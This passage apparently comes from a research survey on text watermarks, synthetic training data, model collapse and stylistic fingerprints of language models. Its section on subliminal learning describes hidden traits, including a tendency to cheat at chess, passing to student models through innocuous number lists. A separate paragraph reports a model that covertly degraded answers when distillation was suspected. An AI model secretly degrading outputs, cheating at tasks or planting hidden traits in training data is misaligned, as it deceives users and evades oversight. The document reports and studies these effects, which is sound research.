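| Generations trained on watermarked text | Only watermarked output | Original text kept, output added | 90% new human text each time |
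|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.525 |
| 2 | 0.938 | 0.703 | 0.527 |
| 3 | 0.996 | 0.755 | 0.528 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.892 | 0.528 |
| Eventually | 1 | 1 | 0.528 |

Accumulating data slows this build-up but doesn't stop it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' limit applies to errors that are independent between generations, whereas a fixed key shifts the probability in the same direction each time. By the tenth generation, human text makes up only one eleventh of the data, too little to hold the probability near 0.5. A steady supply of new human text therefore matters more against a fixed key than against ordinary sampling errors.

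A stronger watermark would act faster. With SynthID-Text's usual 30 layers, one of the two words would be almost certain in the first generation. If 90 per cent of the text were human-written, that word's probability would still settle only near 0.55.

Real models would probably shift much less than this, because most four-token windows are too rare for them to learn the tilts. The calculation is most relevant to common phrases that leave a real choice of next word, and to a company that trains new models mostly on its own watermarked output. For those phrases, the same tilt recurs in each new response because, according to *SOLO* (2026), deployed watermarks skip repeated windows only within a single response.

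Even in the extreme case, both words could remain about equally common overall, because the key favours different words after different windows. But after any given window, the models would use only one of them.

### Why a new key breaks the build-up

Suppose that the probability of "overcast" has reached 0.75 when the company changes its key. The new key could raise it to 0.94, lower it to 0.56 or leave it unchanged, but the average over all possible keys is still 0.75. The earlier shift therefore remains on average, though a particular new key is as likely to push the probability back down as further up.

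In a loop with no human text, changing the key once per generation isn't enough to preserve variety. The random pushes would eventually leave only one of the two words, though nobody could predict which. A few phrases spread in a similar way under Liu and Han's changing seeds. Using many keys within each generation, as Mistral's keyrings allow, would preserve more variety.

With 90 per cent new human text and a new key each generation, the probability would typically stay within about 0.02 of 0.5. The effect of an old key would shrink to a tenth of its previous size with each later generation.

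The fixed-key effect and ordinary collapse respond differently to larger datasets. More text slows ordinary collapse because rare words are less likely to disappear by chance. But it also makes a fixed tilt easier to learn, because the model sees more examples of each watermark window. An experiment could separate the two effects by running the same loop with unmarked text, with one unchanged key, and with a new key each generation. Any decline in the unmarked loop would be ordinary collapse, so only the additional decline in the other two could come from the watermark.

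### When a watermark could slow collapse

A watermark might also reduce collapse by helping developers tell human text from machine text. Kanabar and Gastpar (2026), in *Minimax bounds for watermarked and masked recursive discrete distribution estimation*, worked out how accurate a watermark detector would have to be. Their simple model repeatedly estimates the frequencies of a fixed set of items from a mixture of real samples and its own earlier output. They assumed that the watermark doesn't distort the output, so their theory covers only the benefit of watermarking.

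If a share a of n samples is human and nobody can tell which ones, the mixture is worth about n × a² purely human samples. With perfect labels it is worth n × a. A detector that never flags human text but misses a share m of machine text multiplies the unlabelled value by 1 / (a + (1 − a) × m). For a million samples, ignoring constant factors, this gives:

| Human share | No labels | Detector that misses 20% | Perfect labels |
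|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 35,700 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 480 | 10,000 |

When human text is rare, the machine text that a detector misses outnumbers it, even if the detector misses only a small share. The detector in the table provides over a third of the value of perfect labels when 10 per cent of the samples are human, but only about a twentieth when 1 per cent are. Kanabar and Gastpar conclude that a watermark remains useful only if the share of machine text the detector misses shrinks along with the share of human text.

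Text from models without a watermark also counts as missed. If half of all machine text were missed, the value at a 10 per cent human share would fall from 35,700 to about 18,200.

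## Models deliberately trained on synthetic text

Developers who choose to use synthetic text usually prepare it more carefully than was done in the collapse experiments, most of which used raw model output. A common method is rephrasing, in which a model rewrites existing web pages and the developer trains on the rewrites alongside ordinary pages. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for a model that trained on 17 trillion tokens. About 6.5 trillion of the synthetic tokens were rephrased web text.

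### Rephrased pages and generated textbooks

For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. Their ordinary text came from Common Crawl without quality filtering. An open-weight Mistral model with 7 billion parameters then produced three kinds of synthetic text:

- rewrites of web pages in the clear style of Wikipedia
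- rewrites of web pages as questions and answers
- textbook chapters, for which the model received only keywords or outlines taken from the pages.

The researchers trained models on web text alone, on each kind of synthetic text alone, and on mixtures that were one third or two thirds synthetic. They measured how well each model predicted unseen English text from a range of sources.

When the datasets were large, the mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same accuracy as web text alone 5 to 10 times faster. At a fivefold speed-up, training on 20 billion tokens of the mixture gives the same accuracy as training on 100 billion tokens of web text. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text, and textbooks alone were clearly worse than web text. A mixture with one third textbooks overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, but one with two thirds never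 did.

Kang and colleagues tested other proportions with about 400 more models and conclude that the best share of rephrased text is around 30 per cent. This figure is approximate because they tested 20 and 50 per cent but nothing in between. For textbooks, the best share was often below 5 per cent in small experiments and grew with scale.

These gains seem to conflict with the strong collapse theorem, which predicts that even a small synthetic share eventually stops a model from improving. But the theorem compares synthetic data with real data of exactly the kind the model is tested on. Unfiltered web pages are full of errors and clutter, so a rewrite can be better training material than the original. Kang and colleagues project that every mixture they studied would eventually beat web text alone, although their projection comes from models far smaller than today's largest.

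The speed-up also needs some qualification. It leaves out the cost of generating the rewrites, and a well-filtered crawl would be harder to beat.

### Gains from larger corpora

*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes a corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens from the chip company NVIDIA, of which 1.9 trillion are synthetic. To measure the effect of the synthetic text, the researchers trained four models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. Rewriting the low-quality pages raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 52.5 to 54.0 per cent. In a second comparison, one model was trained on the best pages, each repeated eight times. Replacing four of those repetitions with synthetic versions raised the average from 55.8 to 56.7 per cent.

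These are modest gains from single training runs. In the first comparison, the MMLU score fell from 48.2 to 47.1 per cent. Su and colleagues suggest that the rewriting may have introduced false information, but they didn't check the rewrites against the originals.

DatologyAI, which sells data curation, reports a much larger effect in *BeyondWeb* (2025). An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 40 per cent BeyondWeb text and 60 per cent ordinary web text needed 23.2 billion tokens to match the result of 180 billion tokens of web text alone. But the company rewrote carefully selected pages, while the comparison corpus had little filtering, so the 7.7-fold speed-up reflects selection as well as rewriting.

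A smaller experiment in the same paper separates the two better. Each model had a billion parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens, half of them from high-quality web pages. The average score was 45.6 per cent when the other half came from unselected pages, 48.6 when it came from unselected pages rewritten by a model, and 49.2 when it came from rewritten high-quality pages.

The open corpus FinePhrase has 486 billion tokens, all rewritten from web pages. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) tested FinePhrase's four formats on models with 1.2 billion parameters. The table gives average scores on 12 benchmarks after training on 21 billion tokens. Training on the best-performing filtered web corpus gave a score of 13.77.

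| Web pages rewritten as | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half web text |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Question lists | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Repeated runs with different random seeds varied by 0.16 to 0.49 points. Adding web text therefore clearly helped three of the formats and made no measurable difference to the fourth.

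Niklaus and colleagues found the best synthetic share to be 60 to 80 per cent, about twice the figure from Kang and colleagues. The difference probably comes from what each team measured. Kang and colleagues tested how well models predict ordinary prose, whereas Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks, many of which consist of questions that the FinePhrase formats resemble. The table format raised the score on one reading test by almost 19 points but lowered it on a test of everyday common sense.

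### What makes synthetic text useful

The textbooks may have done worse than the rewritten pages because the model wrote each chapter from a few keywords and otherwise relied on what it had learned in training. The rewritten pages took their subjects and most of their facts from existing documents.

Synthetic text isn't necessarily harmful, even when it's generated without close guidance. In *BeyondWeb*, a model trained twice on the same 10 billion tokens of web text scored 45.5 per cent. Replacing one of the two passes with machine-written continuations of the pages raised the score to 46.2, the same as training on 20 billion tokens of web text without repetition. With BeyondWeb's more varied rewrites, the score reached 50.4. The model that wrote the continuations had been trained on far more than 20 billion tokens, so it may have added knowledge that the pages didn't contain.

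Variety in synthetic training text seems to matter more than neatness. Niklaus and colleagues asked several models to turn web pages into mathematics problems, and looked at 10,000 results from each. Qwen 3 began 7,619 of its results with exactly "Problem:", while SmolLM2 used 1,897 different openings. In a smaller sample, SmolLM2 completed only 68 per cent of its solutions and Qwen 3 completed all of its own. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's rewrites scored 16.55 on average across the four formats, compared with 14.49 for those trained on Qwen 3's.

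The researchers call Qwen's uniformity "template collapse" and attribute the gap to it. They may be right, but SmolLM2's training had included rewriting, which could also help explain the gap, and the overall correlation between rigid formatting and lower scores was weak (−0.29).

Filtering removes obvious faults. Su and colleagues discarded incomplete results and passages under 50 tokens, and deleted stock openings such as "Here is a paraphrased version:". Where a task has a right answer, a developer can also check the output by running a program's tests, comparing a solution with a known result or running a proof through a proof checker. Meta's researchers, for example, kept only the mathematical solutions that reached the right answer. Rewritten prose has no equally simple test. SmolLM2's many unfinished solutions suggest that broad pretraining tolerates some errors, but a developer who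 wants to teach reliable problem-solving has more reason to check.

Machine-written text from a web crawl has none of these safeguards. The developer doesn't know which model wrote it, whether the model worked from a source document or whether anyone checked the result. An article that a website generated from a popular search term probably resembles Kang and colleagues' textbooks more than their rewrites. Their results suggest that a small share of such text could be harmless or even useful, while a large share would slow training. Generated web articles may well be worse than those textbooks, which came from varied prompts and passed through a light filter.

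### Watermarks in purchased datasets

Kang, Su, Niklaus and their colleagues all used open-weight models to generate their corpora. A developer who runs such a model controls the sampling software and can leave the watermark out. Developers also have little reason to buy simple rewrites from a commercial service, since a small model is often enough. Kang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter generator did better than one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion brought no further gain. In Niklaus and colleagues' tests, a billion parameters were enough for most formats.

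Buying synthetic text makes more sense when developers need solutions to difficult problems, computer code or answers for fine-tuning. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* notes that developers often fine-tune on the output of services such as ChatGPT or Claude to avoid the cost and difficulty of preparing data themselves.

Whether that output has a watermark depends on the seller. OpenAI's API returns unwatermarked text by default, while Anthropic's returns watermarked text. Anthropic describes no setting that reliably turns the watermark off.

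A purchased dataset may contain the choices of a single key throughout, with no other company's key to offset them. Suppose such text supplies 30 per cent of the places where a model chooses between "overcast" and "grey" after "today was cold and", and the key raises "overcast" from 0.50 to 0.75. The probability in the whole mixture is then

0.70 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.75 = 0.575

That is six times the shift in the earlier example, where one company's text had a 5 per cent share. A model would also need only about 180 examples of the choice, instead of 6,400, for the shift to be twice the random variation. Most four-token windows would still be too rare to appear that often, but a dataset produced with one set of instructions repeats many of its phrases.

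Openings are the most vulnerable to distortion because all the answers may share the same first watermark window. Under Gumbel-max, a million rewrites that could each have begun in several equally likely ways would then all begin with the same word. Even a generator that normally varies its openings could therefore produce the uniformity that Niklaus and colleagues observed in Qwen's output. A developer could reduce the effect by varying the instructions, deleting stock openings or buying text from several companies that use different keys.

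Watermarking can also undermine the common practice of generating many solutions to the same problem and keeping the correct ones. If a model solves a problem 30 per cent of the time, 16 independent attempts have a 99.7 per cent chance of including a correct solution. *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (2026) notes that Gumbel-max with one key would make all the attempts identical. The chance of getting a correct solution would then still be only 30 per cent.

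That is the extreme case, and methods that preserve more randomness would lose less. *SOLO* describes how repeated context masking can protect a whole batch of answers instead of one, but buyers can't add this masking to a service they don't run.

### Evidence on what such a dataset does to a model

Fine-tuning tests have found little harm from fully watermarked datasets. The Llama students showed no large loss of ability, and Meta's mathematics students did about as well with a watermark as without one. *Waterfall* (2024), a paper on watermarks for text owners, compared five pairs of fine-tuned models. In every pair, the model trained on watermarked text had higher perplexity on two test collections, by at most 1 per cent.

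Five results in the same direction would occur by chance about one time in 16, so there may be a real but very small negative effect. Waterfall adds its watermark by having a model paraphrase the text, and the paraphrasing could account for some of the difference.

*Watermarking LLM-Generated Datasets in Downstream Tasks* (2025) also reports no loss of usefulness in models trained on marked datasets, even though the marks carried over with a success rate above 90 per cent. But the researchers deliberately added features to the datasets as marks, and at least one earlier method they built on used writing style. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effects of a key that influences individual words.

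None of these tests covers a large pretraining corpus bought from a commercial watermarked service. Niklaus and colleagues' set-up would suit such a test well. Researchers could generate the same rewrites with and without SynthID-Text, then train five models on each version, using a different watermark key for each model trained on watermarked text. If scores varied no more than in the seed tests, these ten runs could detect a loss of about one point. For comparison, synthetic text improved scores by 4.7 to 5.2 points in those tests.

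Sellers may also object to the training itself. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 originally had a hidden safeguard that could degrade or alter answers when the company suspected distillation. In June 2026, Anthropic apologised and said it would instead openly route flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Secretly degraded answers in a dataset could harm a student model much more than a watermark, and checking for the watermark wouldn't reveal which answers were affected.

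### Discarding everything with a watermark

Discarding all watermarked text to avoid model collapse would remove some poor articles, but also checked proofs, working programs and careful translations of human writing. It would also keep every poor article from models that don't watermark their text.

The FinePhrase experiments show that such a rule could remove text that improves models. Models trained only on high-quality web text scored 11.82. Replacing half of that text with rewritten low-quality pages raised the score to 12.99. If the generator had watermarked the rewritten pages, the rule would have removed them.

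For purchased text, limiting how much of the corpus comes from any one key would address the risk more directly. The developer can apply that limit using its own purchase records, without access to the seller's detector.

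## Word habits and hidden traits that spread without a watermark

Text from a language model has statistical biases even without a watermark. Some words, such as "delve", are more common in it than in human writing. It can also have a recognisable style, and sometimes a hidden preference that another model can learn from it. These biases reach later models through the same web pages and purchased datasets as watermarks do, so they provide a comparison for judging the size of a watermark's effect.

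### Excess words in medical papers

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, borrowed a method from studies of excess deaths during the Covid pandemic. They took 14.4 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained a given word. They then extended the word's 2021–2022 trend to 2024 to estimate how common it would have been without ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022. They counted any use above that estimate as excess.

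"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, and "underscores" in 10.9 times as many. For a common word, the difference in percentage points is more informative than the ratio. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 4.5 points higher than expected, which suggests that a model had written or edited at least 4.5 per cent of all abstracts. To raise this lower bound, the researchers counted abstracts with at least one of 222 rarer style words and found an excess of 11.1 points. A separate group of ten common words, including "crucial" and "notably", gave an excess of 11.0 points. They concluded that a model had written or edited at least 10 per cent of abstracts from 2024.

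The types of excess words support this explanation. In 2021, nearly all of the 189 excess words concerned the subject of the research, such as "remdesivir". In the first half of 2024, nearly all of the 382 excess words concerned style. A new disease can make "coronavirus" more common, but it would hardly affect the use of a style word like "showcasing".

The method misses many edited papers, as Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, explain. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50 per cent of abstracts, compared with an expected 33 per cent. A model can add the word only to the 67 per cent of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it, so the share it edited must be at least 17/67, or 25 per cent. In general, if q is the actual share and p the expected one, the lower bound is

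(q − p) / (1 − p)

The researchers applied this formula to groups of words and kept the group with the highest bound. Nearly every text that a model has edited contains at least one word from such a group, so they treat the result as an estimate of the true share. They applied it to about 1.2 million open-access papers:

| Papers with signs of AI-assisted writing | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
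|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the abstract | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Anywhere in the main text | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

The 89 per cent counts every paper with at least one edited paragraph, so it doesn't measure how much of the text models wrote. In random passages of 255 words, the December figure was 68 per cent for discussion sections and 32 per cent for descriptions of methods.

The estimate also depends on what people would have written without chatbots. If 97.8 per cent of papers contain at least one word from a group and the old trend predicts 80 per cent, the formula gives 89 per cent. But if people's own habits had changed so that 90 per cent of purely human papers contained one of the words, the right answer would be 78 per cent. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but point out that their results agree with surveys of researchers.

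*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) examined 14,484 common English words and found changes in how often slightly over a thousand were used. That is about 7 per cent, which is a noticeable change in style. "Establish" and "underscore" became more common, while plain words such as "good" and "happen" became rarer. The paper calls the number of changed words negligible beside the tens of millions of unique words in its dataset, but most of those must be names, codes and misspellings.

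### Do people copy the words?

A paper can contain "delve" because its author pasted in a model's sentence, so written text can't show whether people have adopted the word. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked at unscripted podcasts instead. They estimated how common each word would have been without ChatGPT by combining the frequencies of other words that had followed a similar trend before ChatGPT's release.

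In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to about 44 per cent above this baseline 13 to 18 months after the release, then fell to 15 per cent below it in the most recent months. The fall began around the time OpenAI made a newer model free and "delve" became widely known as a sign of AI writing. The increase lasted longer for other words, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase". Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in speech and 8 less common, although the change was statistically clear for only 13 of the 28 and 2 of the 8.

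The researchers also ran an experiment with 496 people, who played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word in 58 per cent of cases and the alternative in 23 per cent. Because the synonym was chosen at random, this is good evidence that people copy a chatbot's words, but the experiment tested this only over a few minutes. The podcast data suggest that some of the copied words don't last.

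Writers may also avoid words that make them look like chatbot users. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a computing conference, cites earlier work by Geng and Trotta, who found that the use of several typical AI words dropped sharply in early 2024 after people learned to recognise them, while the use of "significant" kept rising. A list of typical AI words therefore becomes outdated quickly.

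### Recognising a model by its style

A distributional fingerprint is a statistical pattern in a model's text that identifies the model without a watermark key. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, then trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each to tell the models apart. On new answers, the classifier identified the right model 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

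The researchers then altered the texts to find out where the fingerprint was, and trained a new classifier on each altered version:

| What the classifier was given | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original text | 97.1% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% |
| Only the formatting, such as headings and bold type | 73.1% |

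Much of the fingerprint is in word choice, since the order of the words hardly matters. For example, ChatGPT often wrote "certainly" and "such as", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". But some of the fingerprint must be in the content, because it survives translation, which replaces every word. ChatGPT's answers tended to be longer and more detailed than Claude's.

OpenAI's watermark detector recognised only 17 per cent of passages after synonyms had replaced a quarter of the words. That figure isn't directly comparable with Sun and colleagues' result, because their classifier was trained on paraphrased examples and only had to choose among five models, whereas a watermark detector must handle text from any source with very few false alarms. Still, paraphrasing replaces the token sequences that a watermark depends on while leaving a model's tendency to write long explanations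 largely intact.

The researchers also compared texts that one Llama model had generated with different sampling methods. Their classifier could tell two methods apart at most 59.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They didn't test watermarks, but a watermark is also applied during sampling, and a distortion-free one may be just as hard to recognise by style. The first word of an answer could be an exception, because a fixed key can give many answers the same opening, and Sun and colleagues' classifier was right about half the time from the first token alone. An observer might then notice the repeated openings without knowing that a key caused them.

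### How a style passes to other models

Fine-tuning can copy a model's fingerprint almost completely. Sun and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one on answers from Llama and the other on answers from Gemma. A classifier could tell the two students apart 98.9 per cent of the time. They also trained a Llama model and a Gemma model on the same ChatGPT conversations, which made the two hard to distinguish, with accuracy falling from 96.5 to 59.8 per cent. In both experiments, the students and their teachers belonged to different model families.

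The habits a student model copies from its teacher depend on the task. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, trained students for narrow tasks such as summarising. Shared word sequences did not reliably identify the teacher, but students did copy their teachers' preferred grammatical patterns, such as an adjective followed by two nouns. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) found similar copying in mathematics and conversation, even after removing the formatting markers that students might simply have memorised.

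A more conspicuous sign is a model that names the wrong developer as its maker. *Just Ask* (2026) questioned 41 models and found that 11 did this. Five named OpenAI, four DeepSeek and four Anthropic, and some gave more than one answer. *STEMMA* (2026), which used prompts designed to confuse models about their identity, found that most of the wrong answers named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) describes a related mistake, in which models refer users to another company's documentation.

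*Just Ask* attributes the wrong names to fine-tuning data from the leading companies. That is plausible, but a model could also learn from ordinary web pages that AI assistants are usually called ChatGPT. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models to identify themselves without the usual background instructions. The models identified their family correctly but not their version, and Variengien suspects that text about older models shapes such answers more than a model's own behaviour does. A wrong name is therefore weaker evidence of copying than a matching style.

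### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger kind of inheritance, which they called subliminal learning. A student can acquire a teacher's preference from text that doesn't mention it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with these steps:

1. The researchers instruct the teacher to love a particular animal, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
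2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student starts as a copy of the same model, without the instruction about the animal.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training and, in one set-up, in 50.4 per cent after training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves. In a later experiment, reported in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), a student model named cats 87 per cent of the time after training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that favoured cats.

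Cloud and colleagues explained this with a theorem about models that share starting weights (the parameters from which training begins). In a simplified version, let θ be the shared weights and let the teacher's weights be θ + εa, where a is the direction of the change that gave it the preference and ε is small. Let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. On any input, including a list of numbers, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about εJa.

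If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by ηεJᵀJa, where η is the learning rate. To see whether this step points towards the teacher, we multiply it by a:

a · (ηεJᵀJa) = ηε |Ja|²

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the subject of the training text. As the student learns to imitate the numbers, it also moves towards the weights that produce the preference. If the student starts from different weights, its table replaces one of the two Js, so the expression is no longer a square and the guarantee no longer holds. The theorem covers one small step and doesn't establish how strong the preference will become.

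It also doesn't quite fit a teacher that has the same weights as the student and was only given an instruction. For that case, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in roughly one direction, and the student learns a similar shift. Adding the learned shift to an untrained model gave it the preference too, and reversing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the preference. Other models represent the same concept in a different direction, so the same numbers have little effect on them.

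### Transfer between different base models

The base model is the model that the teacher and student both start from. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found no transfer of a love of owls from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Newer experiments show that transfer can sometimes occur without a shared base model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small students and counted how often one gave the teacher's preferred animal a higher probability than every control student did. The control students had trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

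| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Chance would rarely produce more than about 4 per cent in the middle column, so some transfer occurs between unrelated models. But most such runs showed no transfer that stood out from the controls, and the rise was usually small when there was one. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came only after so much training that the student became worse at ordinary language.

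The effect arises partly because some numbers were more common in the biased teacher's lists. Tang and colleagues replaced each number with a random one drawn according to the teacher's frequencies, which removed any pattern in the order. The new lists still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect when teacher and student were the same Pythia model, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. In Pythia, at least, the preference spreads partly through overused numbers, which act as a kind of excess vocabulary.

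### How fragile the effect is

Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning depends on how the student model is prompted and trained. When they removed the standard introductory instruction used in training, the share of answers mentioning wolves fell from 50.4 to 12.9 per cent. They saw no effect when they trained all of the model's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and concluded that LoRA itself was the cause.

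Feng and colleagues corrected that conclusion. With 25,800 lists, full training produced the cat preference only 3 per cent of the time, but it can transfer a preference with far more data. Penalties that keep the student close to its starting point also strengthened the effect. These are ordinary choices in fine-tuning, so a developer could accidentally create conditions that favour the transfer.

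The effect extends beyond favourite animals. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters, then fine-tuned a student on its answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent. In another test, a student trained on number lists from a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model. The chess student, however, learned from the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 possible tokens at each step, whereas text collected from the web contains only the tokens the teacher produced.

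### Keyed and unkeyed biases compared

Watermarks, excess words, model styles and hidden preferences all pass from text to models, but under different conditions:

| Bias | Same in every context? | Carries meaning? | Needs a shared base model? | Can outsiders find it without a key? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyed tilt | No, it changes with the watermark window | No | No | Rarely |
| Excess words | Mostly | A little, through tone | No | Yes, by counting words |
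| Model style | Mostly | Partly | No | Yes, with sample texts from each model |
| Hidden preference | Partly | Only in the student's behaviour | Usually | Rarely in the text, often in the student |

Researchers can find a hidden preference by asking the student many questions, if they think of the right ones. They may also find it in the student's weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that used only the weights to identify the trait of nearly every student tested.

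A habit that holds in every context changes word frequencies much more than a watermark's keyed tilt does. If "delve" has a probability of 1 in 1,000 at each of a million places in a corpus, it would appear about 1,000 times. A habit that raised its probability to 1 in 100 everywhere would produce about 10,000 uses.

If a model gives "delve" a probability of 1 in 1,000, Gumbel-max with one key makes the word certain after about one window in 1,000 and impossible after the others. If all million windows are different, "delve" still appears about 1,000 times, give or take 3 per cent, as in unmarked text. If there are only 10,000 different windows and each occurs 100 times, about ten of them will produce "delve" every time. The expected total is still 1,000, but the actual total typically varies by about 32 per cent from key to key. This is a distortion, but it is far smaller than the tenfold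 rise from the habit or the 28-fold rise that Kobak and colleagues measured for "delves".

The habit is also easier to learn, because every use of "delve" is evidence for one general rule rather than for a rule tied to a single window of preceding words. This is probably why people can pick up "delve" from a chatbot but not a watermark. Unigram is the exception among watermarks, because its fixed list of favoured words works much like an excess vocabulary.

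### Could a watermark carry a hidden preference?

In subliminal learning, apparently meaningless token choices can change a student model's preferences. A watermark also consists of apparently meaningless token choices, but that similarity isn't enough to conclude that watermarked text could make a student model prefer owls or cheat at chess.

The analogy fails because a watermark doesn't change the teacher model's internal state. A teacher with a preference for owls produces different numbers because its internal state has changed, and a student trained on those numbers moves towards that state. A watermark changes only which tokens are chosen, so a student trained on the watermarked text has no hidden preference to pick up.

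The tilts could still shift a student's preferences by accident, but their effects would mostly cancel out. Suppose that 10,000 different windows each nudge a student slightly towards or away from owls. If the teacher prefers owls and every nudge goes the same way, the total is 10,000 times a single nudge, compared with typically about 100 times if the key makes the directions random.

An unlucky key could therefore still give a student a hidden trait. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, changed models' favourite animals without using a teacher. They trained models on random numbers but left out those they calculated would push the model away from the chosen animal. Watermark keys aren't selected for such an effect, and the numbers that worked best differed between models and even between training runs of the same design. A key that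 happened to push one student towards elephants would therefore probably not do the same to another. The risk should be greatest in a narrow dataset where a few windows recur constantly, because there are fewer different nudges to cancel each other out.

An experiment could settle this by training two groups of student models from one base model on the same kind of text. The text for one group would be generated with twenty different watermark keys, and the text for the other with twenty ordinary random seeds. If the students' preferences varied more in the watermarked group, keys could plant accidental preferences.

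Watermarks can pass between different base models because the pattern is in the text itself, whereas most hidden preferences barely transfer. Gu and colleagues' Pythia student learned the watermark from Llama's text about as well as a Llama student did.

A company that trains a new model on output from an older one with the same base could face both effects at once. All of that text may be watermarked with the same key, and the shared weights make hidden preferences easier to pass on. Regenerating the text without a watermark would remove the watermark's tilts in word choice, but would leave any hidden preferences from the older model.

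## Google Translate's filter and the use of watermarks to clean training data

A company can regenerate its own synthetic text without a watermark, but it can't do that for text other people have put on the web. A developer who wants less machine-written text in a web crawl has to find it first. Google researchers faced this problem eleven years before ChatGPT appeared and proposed a watermark as the solution.

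### Marking translations in 2011

Translation systems at that time learned from pairs of web pages with the same content in two languages. Free services such as Google Translate had made it easy to publish machine translations, so a new system could learn an older system's mistakes. In *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction* (2011), Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues searched the source code of these paired pages for translation plug-ins. In the three worst-affected languages, plug-ins had produced 50.6 per cent of the material paired with English for Tagalog, 44.5 per cent for Hindi and 41.9 per cent for Galician. These figures exclude any machine translations that people had pasted into ordinary pages.

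Earlier text watermarks mostly hid messages in documents the sender had chosen. Venugopal and colleagues wanted to mark everything a system produced, so that its owner could recognise the text later and leave it out of training. Cleaning training data was therefore among the first purposes of watermarks for machine-written text. The team tested the idea on a research system and doesn't report whether Google Translate adopted it.

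Their watermark works on whole sentences:

1. The system produces 100 alternative translations of a sentence.
2. A secret hash function turns each alternative into a series of zeros and ones.
3. The system favours alternatives with many ones, as long as they cost little in quality.
4. To check a document, the owner hashes its sentences, joins the results and counts the ones. In unmarked text, about half the digits should be ones.

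If a document yields 240 digits and 144 of them are ones, that is 24 more than expected, and the p-value is roughly 1 in 800. The researchers used a much more lenient threshold of 1 in 20.

They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches human ones, and accepted a loss of 0.2 points. The unmarked French translations scored 26.45. With this loss in quality, the detector found 85 per cent of the marked text in French and over 90 per cent in Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. It wrongly flagged between 1.8 and 5.6 per cent of unmarked text, depending on the language.

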